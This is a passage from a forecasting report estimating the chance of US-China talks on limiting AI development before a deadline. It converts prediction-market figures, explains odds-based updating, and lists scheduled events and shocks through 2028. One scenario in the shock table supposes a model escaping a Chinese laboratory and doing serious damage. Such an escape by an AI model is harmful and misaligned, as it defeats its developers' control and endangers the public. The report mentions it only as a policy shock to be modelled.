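The last factor cannot be more than 1, so the chance of talks is at least as high as the chance of an agreement. The gap between them depends on how often talks produce an agreement in time.

Metaculus' 9% forecast covered about 30 months, of which 25 remain. Assuming the same chance each month and no agreement so far, the forecast would now be 7.4%. Of the five historical negotiations considered earlier, only the naval one led to a signature within 25 months of opening. Trump and Xi might be quicker, since they could issue a short joint statement after a single session. Some forecasters may also have counted a deal on releasing models. The table shows the chance of talks implied by different assumptions about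 how quickly talks would produce an agreement and which deals forecasters counted.

| Share of the 7.4% that concerns development | Half of talks lead to agreement in time | A third do | A fifth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 15% | 22% | 37% |
| Half of it | 7% | 11% | 19% |

A third seems the most plausible success rate, which gives a range of 11% to 22%. At that rate, a 10% chance of talks implies only about a 3% chance of an agreement on development. The estimate from the three conditions is therefore more pessimistic than Metaculus, unless more than half of the Metaculus figure covers something else.

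The same method can convert the longer-term forecasts. Spreading the treaty forecast of 17% evenly over the months to January 2030 gives about 8% for the 25 months before the deadline. Manifold's 23% for a moratorium becomes about 7%. Both figures are close to 7.4%, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because both questions could resolve "yes" without any talks on limits. An even spread is also crude, because a treaty that takes years to write is much more likely in 2029 than in 2027.

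Plan A requires far more than talks and sets no date. The interview places a president's decision in 2028 or 2029. If a first session took place before 2029 in a quarter to a half of the futures in which the plan happens, the 5–20% would become a floor of roughly 1% to 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. That order would delay talks, so the lower part of the range is more likely.

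Journalists and policy experts expressed similar views in September without giving numbers. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised readers not to rule the two presidents out. The summit that followed produced an incident channel but no slowdown, which is consistent with Campbell's view.

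### How far to trust the forecasts

Some numbers on forecasting sites are hardly forecasts. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) showed a 25% chance that the official dialogue would adopt a common safety test by the end of 2027. Nobody had traded, so 25% was just the starting probability. The automated system that wrote the question estimated the chance at 7%.

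A crowd of 144 is much better, but its members had little reason to work hard on the question. Forecasts are commonly graded by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If no agreement comes, someone who said 9% gets a penalty of 0.0081 and someone who said 5% gets 0.0025. Few people will study arms control for an afternoon to lower their penalty by 0.0056. A single "no" also wouldn't show which forecast was more accurate, since both forecasters expected it.

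Forecasters also have a poor recent record on AI itself. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better, and company heads were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

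Not every forecast was so far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for a hard mathematics test was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Hacking was also the ability that alarmed both governments in 2026. Unlike most people, the AI Futures Project overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. If they are still overestimating the pace, the decision they expect in 2028 or 2029 could also come later than they predict.

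Forecasters who underestimated AI capabilities do not necessarily underestimate diplomacy too. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. People can be badly wrong about what models can do and still be right about how slowly institutions respond. Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions about governments, and US-China talks are closer to those questions than to mathematics tests.

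Surprising progress can still affect policy. At a workshop before the recent wave of government action, professional forecasters from Metaculus thought meaningful US policy on AI was unlikely before 2027, though more likely if an incident occurred. In 2026, after Claude Mythos alarmed officials, the administration applied export controls to American models. It acted sooner than most people would have predicted from Trump's speeches in 2025, though the controls may or may not meet the workshop's definition of meaningful policy.

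In the estimate for talks, faster AI progress matters mainly because it could convince governments that AI is dangerous. If it raised the chance that both are convinced from 30% to 40% and nothing else changed, the chance of talks would rise only from 10% to 12%. Most of the obstacles are in how governments would respond once they were worried.

The estimate was about 15% from the historical record, 10% from the three conditions, and at least 11% from the Metaculus forecast on the assumptions above. The revisions below start from 10%. Starting from 12% would also be reasonable, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and the forecasts predate the September statements in which both governments dismissed a slowdown.

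### Revising by odds

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. New evidence changes them by this rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence given talks) / P(evidence given no talks)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability of talks, or odds of 1:9. The two governments then appoint AI scientists to a joint group on the pace of development, which the forecaster thinks is three times as likely if talks are coming as if they are not. The odds triple to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Tripling the probability instead would give 30%, and would turn a starting probability of 40% into an impossible 120%. Evidence that is a third as likely if talks are coming as if they are not would lower the original odds to 1:27, or just under 4%.

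Under the rule for ordinary news, another session of the dialogue should change the estimate much less than its absence would, because most people expect one. Suppose there is a 95% chance of another session by mid-2027 if talks on limits are coming and an 80% chance if they are not. A session then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, which raises the estimate from 10% to 12%. If no session takes place, the ratio is 0.05/0.20, or one quarter, and the estimate drops to about 3%.

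A forecaster can multiply ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new. If Bessent announces a working group and He Lifeng confirms it the next day, the confirmation was nearly certain once the group existed, so its ratio should be close to 1.

The estimate should also fall as time passes without talks. If the chance of talks is the same each month, an estimate of 10% in December 2026 falls to about 5% at the end of 2027 and between 2% and 3% by mid-2028. It should fall even faster after mid-2028, because officials have needed at least four months to arrange a first session.

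### The calendar through 2028

Several events already have a date or at least an expected season. For each, the table lists the condition it would affect, the news that would change the estimate, and the news that would be merely ceremonial.

| Event | Condition | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it | Ceremony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further dialogue sessions | Salience | AI specialists on both teams, or a restriction on the agenda | No session by mid-2027 | A "constructive" readout |
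| End of the tariff truce, January 2027 | Salience and cooperation | A wider deal that includes talks on AI limits | New tariffs or a halt to rare earth exports | A short extension |
| Chip bills in the US defence act, around the new year | Cooperation | A waiver linked to restraint by both sides | A ban that the president cannot waive | Speeches and hearings |
| Communist Party congress, autumn 2027 | Danger and salience in Beijing | An instruction to restrict dangerous AI development | New targets for AI leadership with no mention of control | Xi's usual phrase about human control |
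| Taiwan's presidential election, January 2028 | Salience and cooperation | Little, even if it passes quietly | Chinese military pressure on the island | Routine diplomatic protests |
| US presidential election, 7 November 2028 | Salience and cooperation in Washington | Support for talks from both nominees by the summer | A Republican nominee who promises to win the race | A sentence in a party platform |

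The dialogue could continue for years without becoming a negotiation over limits, so who is on the teams is more informative than how often they meet. If both governments sent people who could discuss training runs, which did not happen in Geneva, that would suggest they had technical work for those people to do. The next chance to announce such a group is the presidents' meeting in Miami in mid-December.

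A quarrel over the tariff truce would damage the AI talks too, while an extension would leave their prospects roughly unchanged. Only a larger package would be good evidence for talks on limits, especially one that gave China something in return for restraint.

The effect of the chip bills depends on whether they let the president lift a ban. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use the threat of "throttling" to encourage a mutual one. A ban that the president could lift in return for limits on both sides would be such a threat, but one he could not lift would punish China whatever it agreed to.

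Chinese observers watch closely for any softening of US chip controls. Fudan University's commentary on the Beijing summit discussed the controls first, and noted that the debate beforehand had centred on whether Nvidia's Jensen Huang would travel with Trump. Taking Huang along requires no concession from Washington, so export licences that led to actual deliveries would be better evidence that it was willing to bargain.

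The party congress, held every five years, selects the leadership and sets its priorities. In the months before it, Xi has reason to avoid anything that looks like a concession to Washington. Afterwards he may have more freedom, but the officials involved could change. He Lifeng will be 72, past the usual retirement age, and the legislature would normally appoint a new vice-premier in March 2028. A handover then would take up part of the last few months left to arrange talks before the deadline. However, the estimate should rise if a successor responsible for science took over the AI dialogue.

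Taiwan votes two months before that. China fired missiles into waters near the island around the time of Taiwan's 1996 presidential election, so the campaign is a foreseeably dangerous period. A quiet election is the normal outcome and should hardly change the estimate.

The 2028 presidential campaign will make AI more prominent but could make compromise harder. Trump cannot run again, which frees him to make an unpopular deal, though his party's nominee would have to defend it. An announcement by the summer of 2028 would leave time for a first session. After the election, only eight weeks would remain before the deadline, and a president-elect who objected could stall the talks, as Nixon did in 1968.

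### Events without a date

A forecaster can estimate the effect of a shock by changing the chance of each condition and repeating the calculation. The illustrative figures below are for events in early 2027. Each condition's chance assumes the earlier ones hold, and other assumptions stay the same unless noted.

| Event | Danger | Salience | Cooperation | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 65% | 55% | 10% |
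| A model escapes a Chinese laboratory and does serious damage | 50% | 85% | 60% | 18% |
| The same accident, but each government tries harder to win | 50% | 85% | 20% | 9% |
| A crisis over Taiwan | 30% | 30% | 25% | 3% |
| A large jump in capability without an accident | 40% | 65% | 50% | 11% |

The Taiwan row also halves the chance of talks by other routes, from 4% to 2%, because a trade package would be unlikely during a military crisis. Even a serious accident only doubles the odds, and it does not help at all if fear makes both governments race. After an accident, the best evidence of whether a government wanted limits would be how it treated its own companies. An order to stop a domestic training run would be a strong sign that it preferred restraint. Condolences, emergency meetings and a call on the incident channel would not be informative, because governments would do all of these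 things whether or not they wanted limits.

A jump in capability is the most likely of these events, because forecasters have often underestimated progress. It would make AI seem more dangerous but could make the two governments less willing to cooperate. If an American company made the jump, Washington would have more to lose from a limit and Beijing would be negotiating from further behind. If a Chinese company did, American officials might treat it as a reason to speed up American development. A record test score would not change much by itself. A joint statement that models could replace AI researchers would matter more, because such a model could make the next one much more dangerous.

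Industry appeals are weaker evidence. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed commitments made in September by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Their support made a limit easier for Washington to impose, but Trump and the Chinese Foreign Ministry rejected a slowdown almost immediately. A similar appeal in 2027 should change the estimate only if either government responds differently.

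The US government could also take control of an AI company. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave this a 23% chance of happening before 2029, up from 20% in Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). Control would make it easier for a president to enforce a limit, but he might want it to develop AI faster. This report's estimate should rise if the government used its power to slow training and offered China the same terms, and fall if it gave the company more chips and a deadline.
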